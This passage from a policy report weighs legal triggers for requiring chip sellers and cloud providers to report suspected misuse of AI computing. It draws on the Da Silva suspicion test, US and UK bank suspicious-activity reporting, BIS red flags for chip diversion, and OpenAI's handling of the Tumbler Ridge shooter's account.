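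The definition is less clear about when a company, as opposed to a person, knows something. Export Law Blog points out that the export rules don't settle whether every employee's knowledge counts as the company's. At a cloud provider, a salesperson may know that a customer is evasive, the billing team may know that an unrelated party pays the customer's invoices, and the network team may know that most of the customer's traffic comes from China. None of them alone is aware of a high probability of misuse, but anyone who had all three pieces of information would be. A reporting law should specify whether the supplier has to combine such information.

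### Suspicion

The leading English explanation of suspicion comes from *Da Silva*. Hilda Da Silva's husband managed coffee bars at King's Cross station in London and claimed wages for three people who were not working there. The money went into bank accounts she operated. Prosecutors charged her with helping him keep it while "knowing or suspecting" that he was a criminal, and the trial judge told the jury that "any inkling or fleeting thought" of this was enough.

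The Court of Appeal disagreed with the judge, although it upheld her conviction. To suspect something, a person must think there is a possibility, "which is more than fanciful", that it is true. A vague feeling of unease is not enough, but the suspicion does not have to be reasonable. Nor does it have to be clear or firmly grounded in specific facts, as it does for blind-eye knowledge. The court also accepted that a person who had a suspicion but honestly dismissed it after further thought might not count as suspecting.

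Da Silva's offense was helping a criminal, not failing to report one, but the court noted that the Proceeds of Crime Act 2002 uses the same word, "suspects", in section 330. That section makes it an offense for people in banks and other regulated businesses not to report money laundering. Suspicion also triggers the duty in Article 18 of the EU's Digital Services Act, though the test there is whether the information a provider has gives rise to a suspicion.

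Suspicion is a much lower threshold than a high probability. An employee who thinks there is only a one-in-ten chance that a customer is a front company already suspects it in the *Da Silva* sense. Suspicion can also arise while the parties are still negotiating, whereas actual knowledge may emerge only after months of use, or not at all.

The drawback is that the duty depends on what somebody actually thought. An inattentive employee does not trigger it, so a supplier could still reduce its duties by having sales staff judge customers. Suspicion is also hard to prove, because an investigator has to rely on emails, chat messages and notes. Employees who know this may stop writing down their doubts, which would make it harder for colleagues to connect one person's doubts with another's.

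### Reasonable grounds to suspect

Section 330 also covers inattentive employees, because it applies to a person who has "reasonable grounds" for knowing or suspecting that someone is laundering money. The US regulation for banks likewise requires a report when the bank "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" that a transaction involves certain kinds of wrongdoing. In both countries, a bank cannot excuse a failure to report by showing that nobody noticed the wrongdoing.

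Suspicion and reasonable grounds for suspicion can each exist without the other. Da Silva's lawyer asked the court to read the word "reasonably" into her offense, and the judges called this "an impossible argument" because Parliament had used both phrases in the same act and must have meant different things by them. They thought a jury would hardly ever find that someone had suspected something without reasonable grounds. The opposite case, reasonable grounds without suspicion, should be more common among chip and cloud suppliers. A junior salesperson might have four warning signs in the file but suspect nothing because they are thinking only about the commission.

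A supplier that can break the law through inattention has to train its staff. Section 330 makes this link explicit by giving an employee who suspected nothing a defense if the employer never provided the training that the government requires. This gives the employer a strong reason to provide the training and to write down what staff should look for.

Whether a supplier must monitor its customers depends on which facts count towards the trigger. If the test covers only information the supplier already holds, the supplier only has to review its own records properly. If the test also covers facts the supplier could have collected, it has to monitor its customers to collect them. That would strengthen the legal objections to compelled investigation in the United States and be hard to reconcile with the EU's ban on general monitoring. A phrase such as "on the information in its possession" would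 avoid much of this difficulty, provided that separate rules required a minimum set of customer checks.

How much inquiry is reasonable also depends on the sale. In its 2004 proposal, the Bureau of Industry and Security expected more inquiry from a manufacturer that negotiates a sale of specially ordered equipment, in an industry it knows well, than from a distributor of off-the-shelf goods. By the same reasoning, a provider that spends six weeks negotiating a contract for 1,000 chips should learn far more about its customer than one that rents out a single server through a website.

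Somebody else will judge later what was "reasonable", often after things have gone wrong, so suppliers will be tempted to report doubtful cases to be safe. This is the main drawback of the trigger, and defining misuse more narrowly would probably reduce it more than refining the definition of suspicion.

### A measurable limit

A limit removes nearly all of this uncertainty. The supplier compares the customer's billing record with the limit and files a threshold report if the customer is over it. The report does not imply wrongdoing, so an honest customer has less to fear from it. Both sides can also tell in advance whether a report will be necessary.

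Dishonest customers can also tell what will trigger a report. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and to avoid this, some customers make several deposits of $9,000. Congress made this practice, known as structuring, a crime in itself, even when the money is legal. Banks must also treat a transaction designed to avoid a report as a reason to file a suspicion report.

Customers can split computing power about as easily as cash, which could keep them under a reporting threshold. Suppose Congress set the threshold at the November 2026 rule's limit of 12,000,000 TPP. A customer that wanted 1,000 Nvidia H100s could open two accounts and rent 500 on each, for about 7,900,000 TPP per account. It could also use two providers, or a reseller for half of the order. The rule already counts linked data centers together, and a reporting law could do the same for accounts under common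 ownership. That would work only if the provider knew who owned the accounts, so even a purely numerical trigger depends on customer checks.

A ban on splitting would also require suppliers to judge customers' motives again. Many customers have two accounts for ordinary reasons, such as separate research and product teams with separate budgets, so the law would have to forbid only splitting meant to avoid a report.

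### One order under all five triggers

Suppose a company registered two months ago wants to rent 1,000 H100s from a cloud provider in Singapore, through a reseller. Its registered owners are two holding companies whose own owners are unclear, and it refuses to say who will use the chips. Suppose also that the provider must report any customer that is secretly renting for a company headquartered in China. The law could use any of the five triggers for this duty.

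| Trigger | Must the provider report on these facts? | What added fact would change the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Actual knowledge | No | The reseller forwards an email that names a Shenzhen developer as the user |
| High probability | Probably not | Someone in China pays the bills, and nearly all the logins come from one developer's offices there |
| Suspicion | Only if an employee thinks secret use by a Chinese company is a real possibility | The employee looks into the customer's explanation and honestly drops the suspicion |
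| Reasonable grounds | Very likely | Reliable records show that the customer belongs to a Danish drug company and name the research team |
| Limit of 12,000,000 TPP | Yes, at about 15,800,000 | The customer takes 700 chips, or 1,000 of the older and slower A100s |

The answer is least certain under the high-probability trigger. In its 2025 guidance, as Arnold & Porter summarize it, BIS treats a customer's evasiveness about its headquarters as a warning sign and tells suppliers to check the date of incorporation, the ownership and the stated end user. This order raises concerns on all of those points. But plenty of honest start-ups are new, secretive and backed by investment funds with complicated structures, so the facts support real doubt more than a conclusion. The provider's own conduct could change the answer. If a sales director wrote "stop asking, we need this deal before the quarter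 ends", BIS could cite the message as evidence of willful avoidance.

Under the suspicion trigger, two providers with identical files could have different duties. One would have to report because its compliance officer recognized a suspicious pattern, while the other would have no duty because its account manager saw only a large order. A reasonable-grounds trigger would require both to report, which is a good argument for it in a market where some cloud companies have large security teams and others have almost none.

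The limit requires a report on this company, but it would require the same report on a well-known university that rented the same chips. A form listing only the customer and the number of chips would give an authority little help in deciding which of the two deserved attention. The result also depends heavily on where the legislature sets the limit. This rental would have been far too small to report under the 2023 executive order's limit for clusters.

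A law can use more than one trigger. The limit is more useful for deciding which customers a supplier must examine closely than for deciding which ones it must report. The law could require a provider to identify the owners and end user of any customer renting more than a set amount, and to report any of these customers it had reasonable grounds to suspect. Smaller customers would not face the full checks, but the provider would still have to report one if the information it already held was alarming enough.

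### The OpenAI account in Tumbler Ridge

On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people and wounded 25 in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, according to police figures in Q107's *OpenAI's handling of Tumbler Ridge shooter info opens regulation questions*. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025 but had not told the police.

OpenAI runs a chatbot and could read the messages, so its position is very different from that of a company that rents out chips. The case is still useful because detection worked and whether to report depended on the trigger. An automated system flagged the account and passed it to human reviewers. Osman, a reporter for The Logic, writes that the messages referred to gun violence and, citing the Wall Street Journal, that employees discussed whether to alert Canadian police. OpenAI's rule was to alert police only if reviewers found "an imminent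 and credible risk of serious physical harm to others", as BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy* quotes it. OpenAI's policy chief, Ann O'Leary (2026), wrote to Canada's AI minister that the reviewers had not found "credible and imminent planning".

The reviewers may well have applied the rule correctly. An attack eight months away is not imminent in any ordinary sense, so the rule was more at fault than the way they applied it. The *Da Silva* test would probably have led to a different result, since employees who debate whether to call the police presumably see more than a fanciful possibility of violence. That is hard to confirm while the messages and the internal discussion remain private. British Columbia's privacy commissioner has ordered OpenAI to produce documents about the case, and the company is challenging the order, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging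 B.C. privacy order* (2026).

The ban did not keep the attacker off ChatGPT either. O'Leary's letter says that OpenAI found a second account after the attacker's name became public. A cloud provider that drops a suspicious customer without reporting them similarly risks the customer returning under another account.

Nobody can say whether a report would have prevented the shooting. *B.C. sues OpenAI* (Owen, 2026) reports that the government of British Columbia sued OpenAI in California in September, arguing that a single telephone call to the police might have prevented it. This is an allegation, and the police might have found too little in a report to act on. But they could have compared it with anything else they knew.

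An imminent-danger test would work even less well for computing power. It suits an emergency call to local police, but training a model takes weeks or months, and a company renting chips for a barred developer isn't about to act suddenly. A supplier that waited for imminent danger would report almost none of the misuse that export controls are meant to prevent.

### The case for OpenAI's threshold

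O'Leary defends a high threshold on privacy grounds. Hundreds of millions of people use OpenAI's products, the vast majority of them responsibly. Some of these responsible users write crime novels, vent about an ex-husband or ask about a shooting in the news, and a reviewer who sees only the conversation may struggle to tell them from someone dangerous.

*More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (Geist, 2026) adds that low thresholds would expose users to needless police investigations and encourage companies to watch their customers more closely. The same standard would presumably spread to email, text messages and files in cloud storage, because technology companies carry nearly everything people write. Geist would judge OpenAI by whether it had a sound process and followed it, and would start regulation by requiring companies to publish their criteria for going to the police and the number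 of reports they make. If the criteria proved too strict, the government could set uniform ones.

These arguments are strong for private conversations but weaker for large commercial rentals. A company that rents 1,000 chips expects to answer questions about its owners, and a report to an export agency is less frightening than a police visit. The privacy argument is stronger for an individual who rents one server, especially if the provider had to open that person's files to decide whether to report.

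O'Leary wrote on February 26 that OpenAI had made its criteria more flexible several months earlier, because a user planning violence may never mention the target, the means and the timing, and that under the new criteria it would refer the June 2025 account to the police. This is a rare comparison of two triggers on the same facts, although the company made it after the shooting, when the right answer was obvious and ministers were threatening regulation. OpenAI changed the criteria before the attack but contacted the police about the banned account only afterwards. A reporting law should therefore specify whether suppliers must review old cases when the trigger changes.

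### Canada's legal response

Canada introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, on June 10, 2026. According to DLA Piper (2026), the bill would restrict social media accounts for children under 16, place new duties on AI chatbot services and create a Digital Safety Commission to enforce them. It would not require chatbot companies to call the police.

Section 51 of the text published by the Parliament of Canada requires a chatbot to interrupt the conversation and direct the user to a crisis service with human staff if the user expresses an intention to do something that could kill or seriously injure a person. Under section 58, the company must tell the commission what criteria and processes it uses, "if any", to decide whether to notify the police of content that gives "reasonable grounds to suspect" such a risk. It must also report how many notifications it made, to which agencies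 and in what circumstances. It must publish most of this information, but not the circumstances.

The bill thus words its trigger fairly broadly but attaches it to a duty of disclosure. A company with no criteria could apparently comply by saying so. The disclosure duty is close to what Geist recommended, and it would at least let the public compare companies' thresholds. Section 52 lets the government prescribe further measures for these situations by regulation. That power might extend to compulsory reports to the police, but the section does not mention them.

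British Columbia wants more, and its attorney general asked the federal government in September to change the Criminal Code to make AI companies accountable, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* (2026). Marc Miller, the federal minister responsible for Bill C-34, has said repeatedly that he is open to amendments. MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) is skeptical of such promises and predicts that debate will focus on the age limit and the definition of hate speech. As of December 5, the committee had one day of public testimony left and planned to take up amendments in the new year. If Parliament passes the bill as introduced, a company in OpenAI's position could still decide not to call the police, but it would have to disclose the criteria it used.

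## How banks report suspicion, and what the reports achieve

American banks have filed suspicious activity reports (SARs) in their present form since 1996, and most countries now require something similar. The banks' record is the best evidence available on how a suspicion trigger works when thousands of companies have to apply it. Investigators use the reports heavily, mostly to learn more about people they are already investigating. Nobody has found a good way to measure how many cases would have failed without the reports.

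### From a payment to an investigation

A bank first identifies the products, places and kinds of customer that criminals are most likely to exploit. A bank that finances international trade faces different risks from one that lends to local farmers. The bank uses this risk assessment to decide how to use its staff and which customers to watch most closely.

The bank then checks each new customer. If the customer is a company, the bank identifies the people who own or control it, and asks what the company does and what payments to expect. Suppose a dental supply wholesaler in Ohio opens an account and expects sales of about $80,000 a month. The bank can compare the wholesaler's later behavior with that description.

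Software does most of the comparing, which banks call transaction monitoring. If the wholesaler suddenly receives $900,000 from a trading company in Hong Kong and two days later sends most of it to a server reseller, the software alerts an employee. The employee looks at the account's history and may ask the customer for an explanation. Most alerts end at this stage, without a report. The Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large American banks, surveyed 19 of its members in 2018. In 2017 they reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed about 640,000 SARs, or one for every 25 alerts.

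If the explanation is poor, the bank files a SAR. On the form, the bank names the people and accounts, gives the amounts and dates, and explains in ordinary prose why the activity looks suspicious. It keeps a copy and the supporting documents for five years in case an investigator asks for them.

The report goes to a financial intelligence unit, the national body that receives and analyzes SARs. In the United States this is the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury. FinCEN gave other agencies about 540 analytical reports in the year to September 2025, according to its *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), but investigators mostly search the database of SARs themselves. Staff at 464 federal, state and local agencies can search it. An agent who investigates the server reseller two years later can search for its name and find the dental wholesaler.

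Banks also receive information from FinCEN and from each other. When an agency has credible evidence against a suspect, FinCEN can ask financial institutions across the country whether they have dealt with that person. It sent 1,065 such requests in the same year, covering 6,883 subjects, and received 64,259 positive replies. Banks that register with FinCEN may also share information with each other about suspected money laundering or terrorism, and more than 65,000 SARs that year contained references to such sharing.

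FinCEN publishes patterns found across many reports. Its *Financial Institutions Flagged Nearly $5 Billion Linked to Suspected Human Smuggling* describes several that recurred between 2023 and 2025, such as transfers along migration routes and payments between people whose relationship the bank could not verify. A small bank that has never knowingly served a smuggler can add these patterns to its monitoring.

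### The duty in three legal systems

The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body, sets the international standards against money laundering and assesses how well countries follow them. Under its Recommendation 20, countries should require financial institutions to report promptly when they suspect, or have reasonable grounds to suspect, that funds are the proceeds of crime or are linked to terrorist financing. Each country writes this duty into its own law, with some differences.

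| | United States | United Kingdom | European Union, from July 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bank must report when it | knows, suspects or has reason to suspect | knows, suspects or has reasonable grounds to | knows, suspects or has reasonable grounds to |
| Minimum amount | $5,000 | None | None |
| Deadline | 30 days after detecting the facts, or 60 if the bank cannot identify a suspect | As soon as practicable | Promptly |
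| Who receives the report | FinCEN | The financial intelligence unit in the National Crime Agency | The financial intelligence unit of the bank's member state |

The American minimum fits the international standard poorly, because the Task Force wants institutions to report suspicious transactions of any size. The minimum spares banks some trivial reports, and they can still report smaller amounts voluntarily. A dollar minimum would work badly for computing suppliers, because a hacker who rents a virtual server for $20 a month would take more than 20 years to spend $5,000.

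American banks also have to report a wider range of conduct than British ones. The UK duty concerns money laundering, so the bank's suspicion has to be about the proceeds of crime. An American bank must also report a transaction that has no apparent lawful purpose, or that uses the bank to facilitate a crime such as evading export controls. This wider duty is the better model for computing, because a company that rents chips for a barred developer may pay with lawfully earned money, and the suspicion is about what it will do with the chips.

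In the UK, a bank that suspects a pending payment involves criminal property can also ask the National Crime Agency for consent to make it. If the agency consents, or does not refuse within seven working days, the bank can go ahead without committing a money laundering offense. Lawyers call this a "defence against money laundering" (DAML) request. It resembles an export license application more than an ordinary SAR, because the authority can stop the transaction before it happens.

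EU countries currently have separate laws based on a common directive. From July 10, 2027, a single regulation will apply directly in all of them. It will normally give banks five working days to answer a question from their financial intelligence unit. A new EU authority in Frankfurt is responsible for a common report format and for guidelines on indicators of suspicion. The regulation will also apply to many businesses outside banking, including crypto exchanges and dealers in luxury goods, but not to cloud companies as such.

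### How many reports, and from whom

American institutions filed 4.8 million SARs in the year to September 2025, up from 4.3 million three years earlier. They also filed 21.5 million reports of cash transactions above $10,000, the main threshold report in banking. Forvis Mazars' *Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025* (2026), which also uses FinCEN data, gives a lower SAR count of 4.1 million for the calendar year. The two periods differ by only three months, so the counts probably include different sets of reports.

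The UK received 866,616 suspicious activity reports (SARs) in the year to March 2025. The banking sector filed about 84 percent of them, according to the National Crime Agency's *SARs Annual Report Annexes*. Solicitors filed about 2,200, estate and letting agents 890, and information technology and software companies 46.

Most technology companies have no duty to look for money laundering and probably see little of it, so they were never likely to file thousands of reports. But 46 reports in a year from a large industry is a reason to doubt voluntary reporting, which BIS still relies on when a cloud provider turns away a suspicious customer.

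A rise in the number of SARs is hard to interpret. A bank may file more because its customers commit more crime, because its software has improved, or because its lawyers have become nervous (defensive reporting). The authority necessarily learns more only in the first two cases.

### Do the reports help investigators?

The Law Commission, the official body that reviews the law of England and Wales, read a sample of suspicious activity reports (SARs) for its 2019 review of the British system. It found that a significant share did not meet even the low legal standard for suspicion, and that many others lacked information investigators needed. The commission still recommended keeping suspicion as the trigger for reporting, with official guidance on what the word means and a standard form for reports. Reading a sample is a good test of whether reporters understand the law but a weaker test of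 whether their reports are useful, because a badly argued report can still contain an account number that a detective needs.

The best-known figure on the reports' usefulness comes from a Bank Policy Institute survey, which found that law enforcement followed up on about 4 percent of SARs at the median bank. The institute wanted lighter rules and surveyed only its own members, but there is no obvious reason to think that the banks miscounted. However, a bank hears from investigators when they want something more, such as account statements, and not when an agent learns a suspect's second address from an old SAR. The follow-up rate therefore misses much of the use that investigators make of the database.

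Surveys of investigators are far more favorable. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, reported in 2020 on a survey of staff at six federal law enforcement agencies. More than 72 percent had used reports from FinCEN's database in investigations between 2015 and 2018, most often to identify new suspects or to expand an existing case. The office also found that many local police forces made little use of the database, and it recommended that FinCEN do more to reach them.

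FinCEN's own survey is even more positive, with 91 percent of respondents who search the data calling the results valuable. About 1,400 people answered, and FinCEN warns that the low response rate may limit the usefulness of the survey's findings. People who like a database are also more likely to answer a survey about it.

The most informative numbers come from criminal investigators at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency. In the year to September 2025, 11.7 percent of their new investigations began with a report in FinCEN's database, and about nine in ten of those began with a SAR, so SARs started roughly a tenth of all new cases. But 88.6 percent of new cases had at least one report on the main suspect, so reports were available to help with many cases that started some other way.

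The IRS is a favorable example because its investigators specialize in financial investigations. At the FBI, 47.6 percent of active investigations in the organized-crime drug program had links to SARs or cash reports, compared with 15.1 percent in international terrorism. A link does not prove that the report helped. For example, a restaurant owner who deposits cash every week will have many cash reports on file whether or not an investigator learns anything from them.

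Search counts overstate how useful the system is, whereas follow-up rates understate it. Users searched the data 63.9 million times in the year, but 61.4 million of these searches went through federal agencies' own systems, where many were probably automatic. The total also includes searches that found nothing. The number of SARs is an equally poor guide, because one case can draw on many of them. FinCEN gives awards for successful prosecutions that used its data, and the 37 cases nominated in 2025 drew on 16,172 reports, an average of about 437 each.

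British figures come closer to measuring results. The Insolvency Practitioners Association's *UKFIU SARs Annual Report 2024-25 and updated SARs guidance* (2026) reports 57,666 requests for consent in the year to March 2025, which led the authorities to keep a record £382.6 million from suspected criminals. According to The Paypers' *UK authorities freeze GBP 383 mln in suspected criminal funds*, the requests led to 2,048 measures such as freezing and forfeiture orders, about one for every 28 requests.

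A single request accounted for more than £103 million of the total. Without it, the year's figure would have been about £280 million, close to the £272.6 million of two years earlier. The record therefore looks more like the result of one successful request than an improvement in the system. Results would probably be just as uneven under a reporting duty on AI computing, where a few large customers matter most, so an annual total would be a poor measure of whether the duty worked.

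The UK government's *Economic Crime Plan 2 Outcomes Progress Report* estimates that ordinary SARs also helped the authorities freeze or seize assets, contributing to 36 percent of the total value in the year to March 2023. The National Crime Agency collects success stories from police forces twice a year and passes them on to banks in its *Reporter Booklet*. These examples help staff understand why they file reports, but because police forces choose them, they cannot show how often reports produce no result.

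Nobody has compared similar investigations with and without SARs, which would be hard because investigators search the database in nearly every financial case (the IRS did so in 94 percent of its cases). There is strong evidence that investigators want the reports, but only weak evidence of how many of the 4.8 million they could do without.

### The reforms of 2025 and 2026

American regulators now think that banks spend too much effort on reports of little value. In October 2025 they published answers to common questions about SARs, and a Treasury official explained the aim in FinCEN's release (2025) as to "de-prioritize low-value activity". The answers did not change the law. FinCEN (2025) and the banking agencies instead told banks that they did not have to do several things that many had come to regard as compulsory:

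- file a SAR merely because a customer's cash transactions come close to the $10,000 limit;
- carry out a separate review of a customer after filing a SAR, to see whether the activity has continued;
- write down why they decided not to file.

The second item goes back to October 2000, when FinCEN suggested, "as a general rule of thumb", that banks report continuing suspicious activity at least every 90 days. Banks and their examiners came to treat this as a requirement to review the customer again, and FinCEN took 25 years to correct them. An agency that writes the first guidance for cloud providers should expect its suggestions to be treated as requirements too.

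The first item would apply to computing almost word for word, so renting slightly less than the November 2026 limit would not be enough to justify reporting a customer.

Dropping the record of decisions not to file is more debatable. It saves time on thousands of harmless alerts, but those records could show whether employees dismiss the right cases, and that information matters more in a new system than in an established one. FinCEN says a short statement will usually be enough for banks that still want to keep a record. That seems a sensible minimum for suppliers that are learning what misuse looks like.

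In April 2026 FinCEN proposed a broader change to banks' anti-money-laundering programs. FinCEN's *Program NPRM FactSheet* (2026) explains that institutions would have to review the government's published priorities and, as appropriate, include them in their risk assessments. The other banking agencies proposed matching rules, and the Federal Reserve followed in July. Under the Federal Reserve's version, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026), supervisors would focus more on "significant or systemic" failures and less on isolated or technical ones. That should reduce the pressure on banks to report every doubtful customer just to protect themselves.

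None of this was final by late October. Paul, Weiss' *FinCEN Proposes Program Rule to Fundamentally Reform BSA/AML Compliance* notes that the rule would take effect a year after FinCEN finalizes it, and that an earlier attempt from 2024 was never finalized. Haque (2026) reported in *Banks want AML data upgrade to complement US regulatory reform* that there is still debate over whether the overhaul will make supervision smarter or merely weaker. Meanwhile, FinCEN continues to impose large penalties. In August it fined a UBS brokerage $125 million, its largest penalty ever against a broker-dealer.

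Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that the Treasury was also considering raising the amounts at which banks have to report, and might take into account how long a bank has known a customer (PYMNTS, *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers*, 2026). A long relationship is reasonable evidence of honesty in banking, but it would be less reassuring in AI computing, where a respectable customer of ten years can change owners or start reselling its capacity within a month.

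In August 2026 FinCEN permanently exempted American companies from reporting their owners to the government. A cloud provider that wants to know who is behind a new Delaware company therefore has no federal register of domestic owners to check. Banks must still ask their business customers who owns them, but FinCEN proposed in November to change how often they must ask, as WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026) explains.

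In 2023 the UK raised a threshold so that banks could handle certain suspect payments below £1,000 without asking for consent. The National Crime Agency's *SARs Annual Report 2024* found that requests then fell with no marked effect on the value of assets denied to criminals, while the number of refusals rose significantly. Other things changed at the same time, so the threshold's effect can't be isolated, but the result suggests that requests about the smallest payments had contributed little to denying criminals assets. The agency is also replacing its old computer systems, and its magazine *SARs in Action* reported in 2026 that law enforcement users were moving to the new SARs Digital Service.

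### Banks already report suspected chip smuggling

American banks help enforce export controls. In June 2022, four months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, FinCEN and BIS asked them to look out for payments connected with attempts to evade the controls on Russia. The agencies also gave banks a code to write on the relevant SARs, which let BIS find those few reports among the millions filed.

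A second code followed in November 2023 for evasion anywhere else in the world. *FinCEN and the U.S. Department of Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security* (2023), the joint notice that introduced it, tells banks to look closely at payments for several sensitive technologies, including AI chips and graphics processors. It lists warning signs, such as a customer that refuses to name the end user or an item that does not fit the buyer's business, as would be the case for the dental wholesaler that buys servers. FinCEN added that exporters could use the same list in their own checks.

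A bank that finances a shipment may see the contract, the export papers and the buyer's statement about the end use, but a bank that only processes the payment sees much less. Most of the warning signs, such as an odd shipping route or a delivery address at a mail center, also concern goods that are shipped, so they help a bank less when a company in Singapore pays a monthly bill for chips that never leave the data center.

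Banks used the first code on 333 reports between June 2022 and July 2023, according to Export Compliance Daily (2023). That is very few compared with the 4.6 million SARs that institutions filed in fiscal 2023, but Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Efforts to Evade Russia Export Controls Highlighted in New Report* puts the suspicious activity in the 333 reports at almost $1 billion, or about $3 million per report. BIS used the reports to open investigations, seize shipments and add companies to the Entity List, its list of parties that need a license to receive certain US goods.

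BIS has also published a rough success rate for these reports, which is rare in banking. In May 2023 Matthew Axelrod, who then led export enforcement at BIS, said that one in three of the coded reports had been "directly useful", according to Export Compliance Daily's *Recent Export Control Enforcement Actions 'Just the Beginning,' BIS Official Says* (2023). By December 2024 the rate was lower, at about one in nine. Axelrod (2024), in *Assistant Secretary for Export Enforcement Matthew S. Axelrod Delivers Remarks*, reported that analysts had reviewed more than 1,400 coded SARs and acted on more than 160. Acting on a report meant sending a new lead to agents, advancing an existing case or preparing an addition to the Entity List.

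Several things could explain the fall. The first reports may have described the most obvious schemes, and the second code covered more countries and goods. BIS may also have counted differently in the two speeches, or run short of people to pursue leads. One in nine is still a good rate for suspicion reports, and it suggests that a narrow request with specific warning signs works better than a general instruction to report anything odd.

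BIS is short of enforcement staff. Axelrod said that it had about 150 enforcement agents and 40 analysts, for a system that handled more than 32 million exports of dual-use goods (goods with both civilian and military uses) in 2021. *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (June 2026), from the Commerce Department's inspector general, concluded that BIS had not taken adequate action to enforce export controls for China and Hong Kong, the places that a duty on AI chip suppliers would mostly concern.

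FinCEN has continued to use this method for other targets. The ABA Banking Journal describes an alert that gives banks seven warning signs of Iranian airlines buying aircraft parts through freight agents in countries such as Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates.

### What computing suppliers could copy

The codes are the easiest part of the banking system to copy. If suppliers had to label each report by the kind of misuse they suspected, such as diversion of chips or remote use by a barred company, an agency could send it to the right specialists without reading everything first.

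Requests from the authority to suppliers would also work well, especially against a customer that splits its work among several cloud providers. If one provider became suspicious, the authority could ask the other providers whether they served the same company, as FinCEN asks banks about suspects. It would need the legal power to ask, and the providers would need records good enough to answer.

It is harder for suppliers to share information directly with each other, as banks do. Cloud companies compete for a fairly small number of very large customers, and knowing that a developer has just rented 20,000 chips is commercially valuable. Sharing through the authority avoids most of this problem.

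Other strengths of the banking system took decades to build. FinCEN can describe how human smugglers move money because it has thousands of reports to analyze and new convictions to check them against. There are few confirmed cases of AI developers secretly renting chips through front companies, so the first indicators for cloud providers will rest largely on reasoning and on cases of smuggled hardware. No agency is yet responsible for receiving suppliers' reports. FinCEN has the database and the experience but little knowledge of computing, and BIS, which knows the chips, has only 40 analysts.

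Banks and cloud providers differ most in what they can see. A bank knows the amount and date of a payment and usually who is on the other side, but it often does not know what the payment is really for, since a criminal can write "consulting" on an invoice. Much of the bank's work is checking whether the two parties have a sensible reason to deal with each other. A cloud provider cannot make this check because a training run has no second party, and it usually cannot read the customer's work either.

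Old reports may also be less useful in computing than in banking. A SAR on a person stays useful for years because people keep their names and dates of birth. A shell company that a developer sets up to rent chips can disappear when the contract ends. A search on the developer's next shell company will not find the old report unless that report also recorded the directors, the bank account and the source of payments.

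Suppliers have one advantage over banks because they have fewer customers to review. A large bank has millions of customers and needs software to choose which ones its staff should look at. A cloud provider may have only a few dozen that rent more than 700 advanced chips, and its employees have probably met most of them, so they can review each customer and its contract by hand.

Banks and suppliers also see different parts of the same customer. Suppose the dental wholesaler in Ohio had used its $900,000 to rent chips instead of buying servers. Its bank would see money arrive from Hong Kong and go to a cloud company. The cloud company would see a small dental business renting an enormous amount of computing, but would not know where the money came from. If both filed reports in a database that BIS could search, an analyst could connect the two reports in an afternoon.

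## Writing indicators of suspicion

BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*, issued on May 13, 2025, contains the most specific official list of warning signs for suppliers of computing power. It gives eleven red flags for sales of advanced chips and seven checks for companies to make on new customers and cloud companies.

An indicator, or "red flag", proves nothing by itself, but it changes an exporter's duties under the US export rules. According to BIS's *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732*, an exporter can normally rely on what a customer says. Once a red flag appears, the exporter has to look into it and then reconsider everything it knows about the sale. The sale can go ahead if the customer has a good explanation. If the exporter sells without one, BIS may conclude that it had "knowledge" of a violation. The exporter can instead refuse the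 sale or send BIS the facts, usually as a license application.

A longer list of indicators gives suppliers more to investigate and honest customers more questions to answer. If the law requires a report whenever there are reasonable grounds for suspicion, an investigator would probably also use the list afterwards to judge whether the supplier should have been suspicious.

### The eleven red flags of May 2025

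The flags cover a customer's history, ownership, address and line of business, and the capacity of its data center. None of them concerns payment.

| Subject | What the red flags describe | What a chip seller can observe | What a cloud provider can observe |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | The customer received no advanced chips before October 2022, or has received many more since | Its own past sales | Its own past rentals |
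| Ownership | The seller cannot find out where the customer's headquarters or ultimate parent is; a cloud company cannot confirm that none of its users have headquarters in China | The customer's answers before the sale | The customer's answers, and any later change in them |
| Address and line of business | The customer uses a home, a virtual office or an address like that of a sanctioned party; the delivery address is unknown; the recipient is a freight company or another business with no need for many AI chips; the company barely exists online; the purchaser is in a country that needs a license | Nearly all of it, from orders and shipping papers | The billing address and the website |
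| Data center capacity | The site cannot confirm that it has the power, cooling or space for the servers | The site's answers, and more if the seller visits | Conditions at its own sites |
| Payment | Nothing | Who pays the invoice | Who pays each month |

The flags based on purchase history are the weakest. The United States first restricted these chips in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and most companies that now buy AI chips in quantity have either started buying them or greatly increased their purchases since then, so the two flags together cover nearly every large buyer. The first flag is also oddly worded. It applies to any "domestic or foreign" customer that never received "exports" of the chips before October 2022, which includes an American company that has always had its chips delivered within the United States.

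A seller may not know a customer's purchase history, since it sees only its own sales. BIS is better placed to know it, because exporters file shipment details through the government's Automated Export System, according to BIS's steps for exporters. An authority that wants suppliers to consider a customer's earlier purchases could offer to look them up.

The address flags suit companies that ship hardware. A distributor can see that an order for 60 servers is going to a mail center and ask why. A cloud provider doesn't ship anything, so for most customers it has only the billing address the customer entered. The flag for home addresses sensibly applies only when the customer is buying more chips than a person could plausibly use, so a hobbyist buying one graphics card does not trigger it.

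The capacity flag is better because the facts are harder to fake. A warehouse without a large electricity connection cannot run 1,000 AI servers. BIS also suggests extra scrutiny for data centers that can supply more than 10 megawatts to such servers. An eight-chip H100 server draws about 10 kilowatts at full load, so 10 megawatts would run about 1,000 servers, or 8,000 chips, excluding cooling. Running about 758 H100s, the limit in the November 2026 rule, would take only a tenth of that power. A seller that closely checked only 10-megawatt sites would therefore miss many smaller sites that are large enough to break the new rule.

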